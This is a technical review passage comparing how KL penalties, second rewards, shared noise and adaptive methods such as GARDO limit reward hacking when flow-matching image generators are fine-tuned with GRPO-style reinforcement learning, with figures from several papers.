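Liu and colleagues ran this ablation on one base model and do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since the plots of training time for OCR and PickScore extend to about 1,000 and 1,600 GPU-hours, or roughly 42 and 67 hours on 24 GPUs. Without repeats, small differences are weak evidence. The choice of test images also adds noise. With one image for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, a score of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.009.

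The gap of 1.24 in DeQA on the GenEval task, by contrast, is too large to be sampling noise. Even if individual DeQA scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.08 with one image per DrawBench prompt, and the observed gap would be about 15 times that. Only large variation between training runs could explain the gap, and this is less likely because the OCR result points in the same direction.

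The design favours the penalty in one respect, because β differed between tasks to suit each reward while the other settings stayed fixed. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have helped the version without the KL term. Clipping also gave that version little protection. In the *GRPO-Guard* supplement's measurements of Flow-GRPO, no steps reached the upper clipping limit, which is meant to restrain updates towards high-scoring images. The ablation therefore compares the KL term with very little restraint, and does not show whether a better limit on each update could serve the same purpose.

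The KL term also does not remove reward hacking altogether. The conference slides for *Flow-GRPO* say that KL divergence "can effectively prevent reward hacking". The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that "very little" of it occurred, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some remains even with the penalty. The small fall in DeQA on the GenEval task, from 4.07 to 4.01, fits the weaker claim, though a difference that small could also be noise.

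Liu and colleagues saw a related effect in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they compared with Flow-GRPO. Online DPO trains on the best and worst image in each group and has its own β that keeps the model close to a reference. When they searched for the best β, smaller values were not always better, and very small ones could make training collapse. This suggests that Flow-GRPO's objective is not the only one that needs to keep the model close to a reference.

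The later paper *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies a similar method to a discrete flow model, which builds an image from a fixed vocabulary of codes instead of continuous numbers. It compares training on the GenEval reward with β = 0.01 and with no KL term. The penalty reduced reward hacking and significantly improved most of the other reward scores on DrawBench. This nearly replicates Flow-GRPO's GenEval result on a different kind of generator, but the two papers' β values are not directly comparable because the underlying probabilities have a different form.

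*Flow-DPPO* (2026) tests the penalty on FLUX2-klein-base-9B, a larger flow-matching model, with several rewards at once, including preference scores such as PickScore and HPSv2 as well as GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. A light KL penalty of β = 0.001 reduced early hacking of the preference scores and kept the rewards in better balance. The final score on GenEval2, the main task, was higher than without the penalty, and no individual reward ended lower. The penalty probably helped by keeping the easier preference scores from dominating the early updates.

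## Why do DanceGRPO and later methods leave the term out?

Xue and colleagues omit the KL term from DanceGRPO by default because they observed "minimal performance differences" without it. They note that GRPO usually includes the term to stop a model from over-optimising its reward, and they don't argue that image generators avoid this problem. DanceGRPO relies on other safeguards, mainly a second reward and shared starting noise. Later papers rarely explain their choice, and some print the KL term in their objective without giving a value for β.

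### The evidence behind the omission

The May 2025 version of the DanceGRPO paper has no table or curve that compares training with and without the KL term. Its ablations vary which denoising steps the trainer uses, how much noise the sampler adds and how many candidate images the trainer selects from. The README in Xue and colleagues' code repository contains reward curves and debugging advice but mentions no KL comparison.

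The observation is plausible if "performance" means the score that training maximises. In Flow-GRPO's ablation, removing the term also left task scores almost unchanged, but it reduced technical image quality and variety between seeds. For images, Xue and colleagues report HPS-v2.1, PickScore, GenEval and CLIP score, which uses a network trained on captioned pictures to rate how well an image matches its prompt. None of these metrics directly measures technical damage or compares images from different seeds, so the two teams may have seen much the same effect and measured different parts of it.

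### Short runs on preference scores

DanceGRPO's experiments differ from Flow-GRPO's in ways that make the KL term less likely to matter. DanceGRPO trains Stable Diffusion v1.4, FLUX, the video generator HunyuanVideo, and SkyReels-I2V, which animates a still image. Its rewards are mostly learned models of human preference, which, unlike GenEval's object detector, respond to how attractive a picture is.

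The runs are also short. Xue and colleagues show FLUX images up to iteration 300. At 32 prompts per iteration and 12 images per prompt, that run uses 9,600 prompts and 115,200 images. Their training sets always contain more than 10,000 prompts, so the run ends before the model has seen every prompt once. Flow-GRPO's recommended settings generate the same number of images in 100 rounds, and its learning curves run for between 1,200 and 5,000 training steps.

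The KL penalty grows with the square of the drift, so if two runs drift at the same steady rate and one is a tenth as long, the shorter run ends with a hundredth of the penalty. A short run may therefore look much the same with or without the term. Small drift can't be the whole explanation, though, because FLUX's images shifted visibly towards brighter tones and more detail within those 300 iterations.

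In the image-to-video experiments, Xue and colleagues found that only motion quality was left to optimise, since the input image constrains visual fidelity and the match with the prompt. The image therefore already fixes most of what the KL penalty might protect.

For Stable Diffusion and SkyReels-I2V, nothing in the objective limited how far the model moved. Both depend on classifier-free guidance, which compares predictions made with and without the prompt to strengthen the prompt's influence. Training with guidance was unstable, so Xue and colleagues made only one weight update per iteration. Clipping has no effect with a single update, and β is zero, so the only remaining limits are the learning rate, a cap on gradient size and the decision to stop training.

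The DanceGRPO README treats these settings as the practical controls and advises lowering the gradient cap if the reward collapses. For FLUX, it also recommends averaging the weights over recent updates, which gives better-looking images.

### Signs of reward hacking in DanceGRPO's results

The table gives Xue and colleagues' scores for FLUX, all from training without the KL term.

| Reward used in training | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
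|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score but lowered both measures of how well the image matches its prompt. With one image per prompt, the difference between two GenEval scores in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the drop of 0.098 is too large to be chance, but the rise of 0.028 after training on both rewards could be chance.

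PickScore was not used in training, yet it rose most in the run that produced the "oily" images, so it wrongly indicated that the images had improved.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained FLUX on HPSv2, the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160 while the reward kept rising. The GenEval score fell from 62.9 to 59.3 out of 100. Three quality metrics not used in training, PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic, all rose slightly, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own.

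DanceGRPO's samples also lose variety. On their project page, Xue and colleagues compare images from several seeds before and after training, and note that different seeds tend to give similar images afterwards. The Flow-GRPO team saw the same problem when they trained on PickScore without the KL term, but neither team measured it. Xue and colleagues also show no model trained with the penalty, so we can't tell from their images how much of the loss the penalty would have prevented.

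However, KL-free training on a preference reward can produce a model that people like better than the original. In all three of DanceGRPO's human evaluations, which included 240 prompts for FLUX, human artists preferred the trained models' output to the base models'. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised the CLIP score from 0.363 to 0.380 and raised the GenEval score. That model was much worse at following prompts to begin with, so it had more room to improve with any sensible reward and less ability to lose.

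### A second reward as a partial penalty

In presenting DDRL, a competing method, NVIDIA describes Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as relying on either a KL divergence or "heuristics" for regularisation. The clearest example of such a heuristic in DanceGRPO is the added CLIP reward, which Xue and colleagues call "CLIP score regularization" and consider crucial for FLUX.

DanceGRPO doesn't add the raw scores together, because different reward models use different scales. It standardises each reward separately and adds the resulting advantages:

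A_i = Σ_k (r_i^k − μ^k) / σ^k

Here r_i^k is the score that reward model k gives to image i, and μ^k and σ^k are that model's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a glossier finish raises an image's HPS-v2.1 score by one standard deviation and lowers its CLIP score by one. The two changes cancel when the advantages are added, so training doesn't favor glossier images. If the finish leaves the CLIP score unchanged, the higher HPS-v2.1 score still counts in full, and training favors the glossier finish.

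The main difference between a second reward and a KL penalty is that the reward resists only the changes it can detect, while the penalty resists every change in the model's predictions, including harmless and useful ones. The penalty can only pull the model back towards the reference, but a second reward can also push it beyond its starting point. FLUX's CLIP score, for example, ended higher than the base model's.

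Adding CLIP as a second reward reduced the gain in HPS-v2.1 by 43% on FLUX, from 0.068 to 0.039, and by 24% on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Flow-GRPO's runs with the KL term eventually reached almost the same reward as those without it, but they trained for much longer and on different rewards, so these figures don't show which safeguard reduces the reward gain less.

In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised GenEval to 64.9, above the base model's 62.9, but Wang and colleagues report that this only partly reduced the reward hacking. CLIP mainly measures whether a picture contains the right things, and an over-saturated picture can contain all of them.

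Adding CLIP as a reward doesn't protect variety either, because it too scores images one at a time. If CLIP is used in training, it can't also serve as an independent, held-out check on the result.

Xue and colleagues tried another kind of reward that could limit over-optimisation, although they don't present it that way. It gives an image 1 if its HPS-v2.1 score exceeds 0.28 and 0 otherwise. Once every image in a group passes, the reward no longer changes the model, as with GenEval. Stable Diffusion reached 0.365 when trained on the continuous score, so a threshold might prevent much of the late damage. But the experiment tested only whether the method could learn from such a reward and didn't measure image quality.

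### What shared starting noise does

Xue and colleagues use the same starting noise for every sample in a group because separate noises led to reward hacking in their video experiments. They illustrate the problem with HunyuanVideo clips of water splashing in a glass. They don't explain why it happens, but the training gradient suggests a mechanism.

An image's reward is the sum of B, the part that its starting noise determines, and W, the part that depends on the noise the sampler adds later. The gradient multiplies the reward by ∇log π, the direction that makes the sampled steps more probable. For a given starting noise, B is constant, and ∇log π averages to zero over all the steps the model might sample because their probabilities always sum to 1. B therefore contributes nothing to the gradient on average, although dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this only approximately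 true. In a finite batch, B still adds random error to the gradient. Sharing the starting noise across the group removes this error, because every image then has the same B and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

Shared noise therefore partly substitutes for the KL penalty, because it reduces one source of the random drift that KL-free training can't reverse.

Sharing the starting noise does not prevent systematic drift towards features that the scorer wrongly scores highly, and it may speed that drift up. Suppose the starting noise accounts for three quarters of the variance in a prompt's rewards. Sharing it leaves a quarter of the variance, which halves the standard deviation. Because the trainer divides by that standard deviation, a given difference in W produces twice the advantage, and a small quirk of the scorer has twice the effect on the model's update. If the objective includes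 a KL term, doubling the advantage has the same effect as halving β.

In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, Wang and colleagues generated all eight images for each prompt from the same starting noise, and FLUX still became over-saturated. Savani and colleagues also share the starting noise, so that differences in reward come only from the denoising steps, but they keep a KL term in their objective. They evidently don't regard shared noise as a replacement for the KL term.

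Sharing noise within a group also doesn't prevent different starting noises from producing similar images. For each prompt, the trainer uses a different starting noise and improves the images generated from it by comparing them with each other. If the scorer rates one kind of picture highest, training can make every starting noise produce that kind. DanceGRPO trained with shared noise, and the images from its different seeds still converged.

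### Letting the base model finish the image

Some researchers deal with reward hacking after training. In *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) present GCPO, which groups consecutive denoising steps into chunks and updates the model one chunk at a time. In their evaluations, the trained model performs the first 30 of 50 denoising steps and the base model performs the last 20. They take this hybrid procedure from MixGRPO, an earlier method that mixes deterministic and random steps, and say it has proved effective against reward hacking.

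Switching to the base model for the last 20 steps resembles applying an infinitely strong KL penalty to those steps and none to the first 30, but only when generating images after training. Flow-GRPO's penalty also weighs most heavily on late steps, where texture forms. The switch can therefore remove a greasy surface or a grid pattern, but it can't restore variety in layout, which the early steps have already determined.

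GCPO's published scores, and those of the DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO models that Luo and colleagues trained for comparison, are for images that a trained model and a base model produced together. The scores don't show how much the trained model would have degraded the images if it had completed them without the base model.

### Changing how images earn rewards

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to standardisation rather than to the lack of a penalty, because standardisation magnifies the tiny score differences between similar images. *Pref-GRPO* therefore replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

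Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but the trainer standardises both, so this can't be the full explanation. If the comparisons put eight images in a consistent order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, with a standard deviation of 0.327. The best image then has an advantage of 0.5/0.327, or 1.53, even if it is barely better than the others. Win rates do limit outliers. With ordinary scores, one image that stands apart from seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65.

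A controlled test nevertheless supports the change. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX directly on scores from UnifiedReward, its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Converting the same scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift and raised the GenEval score from 67.3 to 68.1. Using a model built for pairwise comparison raised it to 70.5. These results suggest that a better reward signal can reduce the need for a penalty, but the experiment didn't vary the penalty's weight, β.

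### What later papers report about β

A paper's printed objective doesn't reliably show whether training used a KL penalty, because setting β to zero removes the term without changing the formula. Some papers also print inconsistent objectives. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method reuses high-scoring images from earlier rounds, includes a KL term in its general reinforcement learning objective. Its GRPO objective, a few lines later, omits the term but still lists β among its inputs.

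The table covers nine methods, including several from earlier sections.

| Method | Model and reward | KL term | Reason or reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | SD3.5-M; GenEval, OCR or PickScore | On: β = 0.04 or 0.01 (ten times smaller in another version) | Preserves quality and variety |
| DanceGRPO | Stable Diffusion v1.4, FLUX and video models; mostly preference scores | Off by default | "Minimal performance differences" |
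| GRPO-Guard | SD3.5-M and FLUX; GenEval, OCR or PickScore | Off in the models that people compared | Penalty slows learning |
| dFlowGRPO | Discrete flow model; GenEval | Tested at 0.01 and 0 | Less reward hacking with it |
| Flow-DPPO | FLUX2-klein-base-9B; GenEval2 with preference scores | Tested at 0.001 and 0 | Better balance among rewards with it |
| Pref-GRPO | FLUX; win rates from a preference model | In the objective; training set-up lists no β | Presented as part of the standard objective |
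| GCPO | FLUX; HPSv3, CLIP or PickScore | In the objective; hyperparameter table lists no β | Presented as part of the standard objective |
| OP-GRPO | SD3.5-M and a video model; composition, text and preference rewards | Absent from the GRPO objective | No comment beside the objective |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO (Savani and colleagues) | PickScore and other rewards | In the objective | Preserves general capabilities |

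All three methods that tested the KL penalty with a rule-based reward, alone or in a mixture, found that it helped. DanceGRPO found that it made little difference, but trained mostly on preference scores. This fits the idea that the penalty matters more when the reward does not measure how an image looks. GRPO-Guard is an exception because it omits the penalty on GenEval and OCR and relies on modified clipping instead.

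Run length may also matter. DanceGRPO's released recipe trains FLUX for 200 iterations and GCPO trains for 150 steps, far fewer than Flow-GRPO. But most of the short runs also use preference rewards, so the table can't separate the effect of the reward from that of run length. A "step" also covers a different number of images in each paper. Reward hacking can still occur in a short run, as in *Pref-GRPO*, where over-saturation began at about step 160.

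Some later methods may omit the KL term only because they inherited a default. The DanceGRPO README describes a community recipe for training FLUX on eight GPUs, with a batch size of 2 and gradient accumulation over 12 steps. Luo and colleagues report the same settings for GCPO, along with DanceGRPO's learning rate and 12 images per prompt. This suggests that they built on DanceGRPO's code, which would make β = 0 likely even though the KL term appears in their paper. The survey by Liu, He and Li doesn't settle such cases because its summary tables omit β.

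Some otherwise useful results are hard to interpret because β is not reported. The over-saturation in *Pref-GRPO*'s FLUX runs is further evidence of what can happen without a KL term if those runs had none, but if they used Flow-GRPO's penalty, it shows that the penalty failed to prevent reward hacking at that strength. Luo and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. Their DanceGRPO model scored 15.08 on HPSv3 and their Flow-GRPO model 14.90, and both scored 0.67 on GenEval. These scores would support Xue and colleagues' observation if only the Flow-GRPO model had been trained with the KL term, but the shared list of hyperparameters gives no β for either model.

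Testing that observation directly would take fairly little compute, since the released FLUX recipe runs in less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or under 192 GPU-hours. An experimenter could train on HPS-v2.1 alone with several values of β, including zero, and repeat each run. Measuring GenEval, DeQA and the distance between images from different seeds would show whether the small difference in "performance" extends to properties the reward leaves out.

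## How much training does the term cost, and can that be recovered?

Liu and colleagues' learning curves for Flow-GRPO show that the KL term slows training, but the paper doesn't quantify the slowdown. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SD3.5-M with and without the term for the same number of steps. The penalised model made 82% of the KL-free model's progress on drawing text and 58% of its progress on GenEval, and its images scored much higher for quality and variety. Their method, also called GARDO, penalises only a few suspicious images. It regains nearly all of the lost reward but loses some of the quality.

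### The gap at equal steps

He et al. keep most of Flow-GRPO's set-up, including groups of 24 images, and test quality on DrawBench with four images per prompt. To measure diversity, they use DINOv3, an image-recognition network, to turn each image into a list of features, then average the cosine distances between the lists for images from the same prompt (apparently multiplied by 100).

On each task, only one pair of their ordinary GRPO runs differs in β alone. Both runs compute advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

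| Training | β | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, 600 steps | 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, 600 steps | 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

The penalty lowered text accuracy by 6 points and the GenEval score by 13. With the penalty, HPSv3 ended above the base model's score on both tasks, whereas without it HPSv3 fell by 1.38 and 2.79. He and colleagues describe the reduction as more than 10 points, which is true of GenEval but not of text accuracy.

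The diversity scores measure the loss of variety that the Flow-GRPO ablation only illustrated. KL-free training on GenEval removed 27% of the base model's diversity, and the penalty prevented almost all of that loss. A rule-based reward can therefore make images less varied as well as less attractive. The OCR runs also changed a skill that the reward did not measure. The KL-free model's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.57, while the penalised model scored 0.64.

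In He and colleagues' setup, a training step takes about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so 2,000 steps use roughly 218 GPU-hours. Comparing runs at equal step counts slightly favours the penalised run, because it ignores the extra compute used by the reference passes.

### Skipping the division by the standard deviation

He and colleagues report that leaving out this division reduces reward hacking even when β is zero. On OCR, HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32 and diversity from 18.15 to 19.37. On GenEval, HPSv3 rose from 6.73 to 6.91 and diversity from 15.6 to 15.91. The task score fell by 0.01 on both. The change adds no computation, but it recovered only 13% of the HPSv3 loss on OCR and 6% on GenEval.

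*GARDO* gives the same explanation as *Pref-GRPO*, that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in reward, but its fix needs no second model. The fix's small effect may be due to which standard deviation the code uses. *CANDOR* (2026), which presents a method for training image generators without labels, notes that Flow-GRPO's implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which stays fairly large even when all the images for one prompt score alike. The published formula in *GARDO* uses each group's own standard deviation, but if its code inherited Flow-GRPO's version, there was less magnification to remove.

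Leaving out the division by the rewards' standard deviation also makes the penalty stronger at a given β. If the standard deviation is 0.25, β = 0.01 without the division is as strong as β = 0.04 with it. Once the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1, the same β = 0.01 is as strong as β = 0.10 with the division. The 13-point gap that He and colleagues found on GenEval may therefore overstate how much Flow-GRPO's own penalty would have lowered the score at 2,000 steps.

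### Counting to ten

He and colleagues also trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then tested them on ten and eleven. They trained each model for 2,000 steps.

| Model | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

At β = 0.04, the penalty reduced both counting performance on the trained numbers and generalisation to larger ones. At β = 0.01, it still lowered the score by 21 points on the trained numbers, but by only one point on ten objects and not at all on eleven. Most of the KL-free model's advantage over the β = 0.01 model did not carry over to new numbers.

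He and colleagues treat drawing ten objects as a behaviour missing from the base model, but a 1% success rate is weak grounds for calling it missing. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) counts a prompt as solvable if any of 32 attempts succeeds, and a model with a 1% chance per attempt would pass that test 28% of the time. The ten-object experiment better supports the claim that training can make a very rare success common, and that a light penalty doesn't prevent this.

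### Delay or lower ceiling?

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the KL penalty slows training but doesn't lower the final score. Their penalised model reached 0.95 on GenEval, the same as their KL-free model, over about 5,000 steps. He and colleagues stopped at 2,000, so their penalised model may have trailed only because it needed more training. If steps in the two papers are comparable, another 3,000 would take about 330 GPU-hours on He and colleagues' machines.

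Their appendix has a more direct test, which follows one penalised configuration further, using DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO.

| DiffusionNFT run | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, 400 steps | 0.94 | 5.66 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.04, 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 1.14 |
| β = 0.04, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 0.89 |

Tripling the training from 400 to 1,200 steps closed 18 of the 22 points, so most of the gap came from slower learning. The extra steps also lost some of the quality that the penalty had preserved. HPSv3 fell by 1.47, although it stayed above the base model's 9.70. A comparison at equal steps therefore overstates both how much the penalty reduces reward and how much quality it preserves.

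The ideal solution to the penalised objective also suggests that the ceiling is usually too high to matter. If a prompt asks for four clocks, a picture with four gets a reward 0.25 higher than one with three. At β = 0.01 on the raw reward, that difference multiplies the better picture's odds by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A ceiling could matter when the differences in reward are small and β is large. If a prompt asks for nine objects, a picture with nine gets a reward only 0.11 higher than one with eight, which multiplies its odds by 16 at β = 0.04 and by about 67,000 at β = 0.01.

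He and colleagues expect a harder limit in practice. They argue that the penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference, until it dominates the reward and updates shrink. This can happen well before the model reaches the ideal solution, because a real network can't adjust each image's probability separately. The DiffusionNFT run was still gaining GenEval score between steps 400 and 1,200, but it had not caught up. At the strengths people use, the penalty most likely causes a long delay, though strong penalties may impose a real ceiling on fine-grained tasks.

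### How GARDO spends the penalty

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) starts from the observation that an image with a high proxy reward needs penalising only if that reward is inaccurate. Penalising every image also slows learning from images whose rewards are accurate.

GARDO finds the suspicious images by ranking each batch on the proxy reward and on two other scorers, Aesthetic and ImageReward. An image's "uncertainty" is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share it beats on the other two. Suppose an image of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on OCR, but only 20% on Aesthetic and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Only the images with the highest uncertainty receive the KL penalty, with β = 0.04. Initially these are the top 10%, or two or three images in a group of 24.

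The share of images penalised can change during training. GARDO multiplies it by 1.1 when a batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value in a window of 20 epochs, and by 0.9 when the average falls below all of them. In a batch without ties, the average win rate is the same for every scorer, so the average uncertainty is zero. Under the published formula, only ties in the proxy reward can change this average. As more images reach the maximum proxy reward, ties become more common, the average falls and the gate penalises fewer images, even if the scorers disagree as much as before. The effect was probably small, since He and colleagues' plot shows the share staying near 10%.

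The second change is to the reference model. GARDO replaces it with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, and after 100 steps at the latest. The penalty then drops to zero and starts to build again from the new position. (The survey by Liu, He and Li describes this as a gradual average of the weights, but GARDO copies them outright.)

Finally, GARDO favours good images that differ from the rest of their group. It measures the DINOv3 distance from each image to its nearest neighbour and multiplies the advantage by that distance if the advantage is positive. Negative advantages stay as they are, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. The GARDO paper describes this as amplifying the reward for diverse images, but the distances are normally far below 1, so the multiplication shrinks every positive advantage, especially those of near-duplicates. With a distance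 of 0.2, an advantage of 1.34 becomes 0.27, while an advantage of −1.34 is unchanged. Unless the code rescales the result, GARDO learns much more from its worst images than from its best.

In a toy problem with several clusters of high-reward points, ordinary training with a large β barely raised the reward, and with a small β it collapsed onto a few clusters. GARDO found every cluster, including one where the reference model's density was a tenth of its density at the others.

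### What GARDO recovers

The table gives the results after 2,000 steps of GenEval training.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity scaling | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as well as KL-free training did and avoided 86% of the drop in HPSv3 score that KL-free training caused. On OCR it reached 0.92 after 600 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 9.75 and diversity of 21.60, both close to the base model's. On the counting test it matched the KL-free model's score of 0.77 on the counts used in training and scored higher on ten objects (0.38 against 0.28). He and colleagues also report that GARDO learned faster than penalised Flow-GRPO when they trained FLUX, a much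 larger model, on HPSv2.

The GenEval row doesn't support the GARDO paper's claim that its method prevents reward hacking without giving anything up. GARDO's HPSv3 score ended 0.43 below the base model's and 0.90 below that of the model with the ordinary penalty. At 2,000 steps, GARDO is still a compromise, though a better option than either extreme.

GARDO also uses two of the quality scores, Aesthetic and ImageReward, to decide which images to penalise, so good results on them partly reflect the training method. Diversity has the same problem, because it is encouraged in training and measured in testing with the same network and the same kind of distance. That leaves PickScore, CLIP score and HPSv3 as independent checks. On GenEval, PickScore was almost unchanged at 22.34 against 22.40, and CLIP score rose from 28.2 to 29.4, so the independent evidence is good but mixed.

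The experiments also don't show that choosing suspicious images helps. Penalising a tenth of the images with β = 0.04 has the same average strength as penalising all of them with β = 0.004. GARDO's algorithm also divides advantages by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this makes the advantages four times larger, so the average penalty is only as strong as β = 0.001 would be in the run without this division. That is a tenth of the β used for the ordinary penalty. A much weaker penalty on every image might have learned just as fast. GARDO could have ruled this out with a run that used β = 0.004 on every image, or one that penalised a random tenth of the images.

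In another test, the two extra scorers were part of the reward. A KL-free model trained on 80% OCR reward, 10% Aesthetic and 10% ImageReward learned to draw text much more slowly than GARDO. Using the scorers to decide where to apply the penalty therefore reduced text accuracy less than adding them to the reward, at least with those weights.

Training for longer with the KL penalty may achieve much the same as GARDO. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reprints fuller scores for Flow-GRPO's penalised GenEval model, which also reached 0.95. Relative to its own base-model measurements, that model gained 0.16 in ImageReward and 0.03 in PickScore but lost 0.14 in Aesthetic. GARDO gained 0.12 in ImageReward and 0.02 in Aesthetic but lost 0.06 in PickScore. Neither is clearly ahead, so GARDO's main benefit on this task is probably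 a shorter run. However, it has to load two scorers and DINOv3, and *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises methods of this type for the complexity of such extra parts. GARDO's own developers, He and colleagues, doubt whether the approach will scale to video.

The diversity result also depends on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO again reached 0.95 on GenEval, after only 400 steps, and scored 12.17 on HPSv3. But its diversity was 14.57, which is higher than the KL-free run's 11.78 but a third below the base model's. No one appears to have independently replicated GARDO yet, and its tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs.

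### Resetting the reference removes the limit on drift

GARDO's resets keep the penalty small, which is why they speed up learning, but they also let the total drift grow without limit.

A run of 2,000 steps includes at least 20 resets. Suppose the model drifts in a constant direction and reaches the KL threshold of 0.0001 before each reset. After 20 resets, it is 20 times as far from the base model as it was after the first. KL grows with the square of the distance, so the KL from the base model is 400 times the threshold, or 0.04. If the model instead drifted in an unrelated direction after each reset, the total would be about 0.002. In either case, the penalty would reflect little of this drift because it measures only the distance since the last reset.

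Zhu and colleagues show that if training reaches the best distribution for a given β, takes it as the new reference and repeats this K times, the result is the same as the optimum for a frozen reference with β/K. Twenty such rounds at β = 0.04 are equivalent to using β = 0.002, and with more rounds the model concentrates more narrowly on the highest-scoring images. GARDO resets long before it reaches the optimum, so its effective β falls more slowly, but it still falls.

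GARDO's longer OCR run shows a hint of the effect. Between step 600 and step 1,400, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, diversity from 21.60 to 21.03 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. These are small losses over at least eight further resets. Zhu and colleagues saw a far worse case with their own method, where a reference that followed the model too quickly led to images of plain text on flat backgrounds.

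Even so, resets may do something that a smaller β doesn't. In experiments on language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β when the reward stalled worked less well than resetting the reference. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), on video models for robotics, drops the frozen reference and measures its KL penalty from a periodically updated old policy. This saves the memory a second model would take but gives up the fixed anchor.

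### Keeping a frozen anchor and varying its strength

Zhu and colleagues use both kinds of reference. Their method, CRD, trains the model relative to a slowly updated copy of itself and adds a separate penalty for distance from the frozen base model. They multiply that penalty by the image's raw reward, which runs from 0 to 1, so it barely constrains the model on failed images but keeps it close to the base model on successful ones.

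This selection rule also acts as a schedule, because the average penalty rises as the model improves. CRD samples its training images without classifier-free guidance, and *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured an OCR score of 0.13 for SD3.5-M sampled that way. CRD finished at 0.92, so its average penalty would have grown about sevenfold.

In Zhu and colleagues' ablations, the model learned faster with a smaller fixed penalty but usually produced better-looking images with a larger one. Scaling the penalty by reward sped up learning with little visible loss of quality. The full method reached a task reward of 0.93 on GenEval, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.95, in 360 updates that took under 36 hours on at most four H100 GPUs. Its images scored 5.44 on Aesthetic, against 5.39 for the base model, and 0.98 on ImageReward, against 0.87.

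*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) varies the penalty in the opposite direction. Its method, ADRPO, sets the coefficient for each image to β₀ − A, where A is the advantage, so the best images get the weakest penalty. If A exceeds β₀, the coefficient becomes negative and training rewards distance from the reference. Fan and colleagues clip the advantages, which prevents this only if the upper limit is no higher than β₀. On Stable Diffusion 3, they report better alignment with prompts and more diversity than with a fixed penalty. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats that finding without testing it.

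CRD and ADRPO disagree about which images need the penalty, so at least one of them is wrong unless the choice matters less than their designers think. A high score may mean that the model has found a good image or that it has fooled the scorer, and neither rule can tell these apart. GARDO's gate at least checks for signs of which has happened. But all three methods relax the penalty somewhere, and none of these comparisons separates the benefit of choosing the right images from the benefit of a lighter or later penalty overall.

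The choice of reference model can matter as much as β. Cao and colleagues keep a frozen reference because the moving copy that steadies their updates does not limit long-run drift. Their method, AGA, reached 0.96 on GenEval after 200 updates, or 230,400 images, with an ImageReward of 0.97 compared with the base model's 0.92. That run used classifier-free guidance for sampling, testing and the reference. With guidance off for all three, GenEval was still 0.94 but ImageReward fell to 0.54. The unguided base model is a poor reference, with an ImageReward of −0.50. Because sampling changed along with the reference, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the penalty.

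On the OCR task, AGA reached 0.97, but ImageReward fell to 0.79. Still, training with a frozen reference evidently doesn't have to take thousands of steps, and a light penalty can even help with the main task, as it did in the *Flow-DPPO* runs with several rewards.

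## Can limits on each update replace the KL term?

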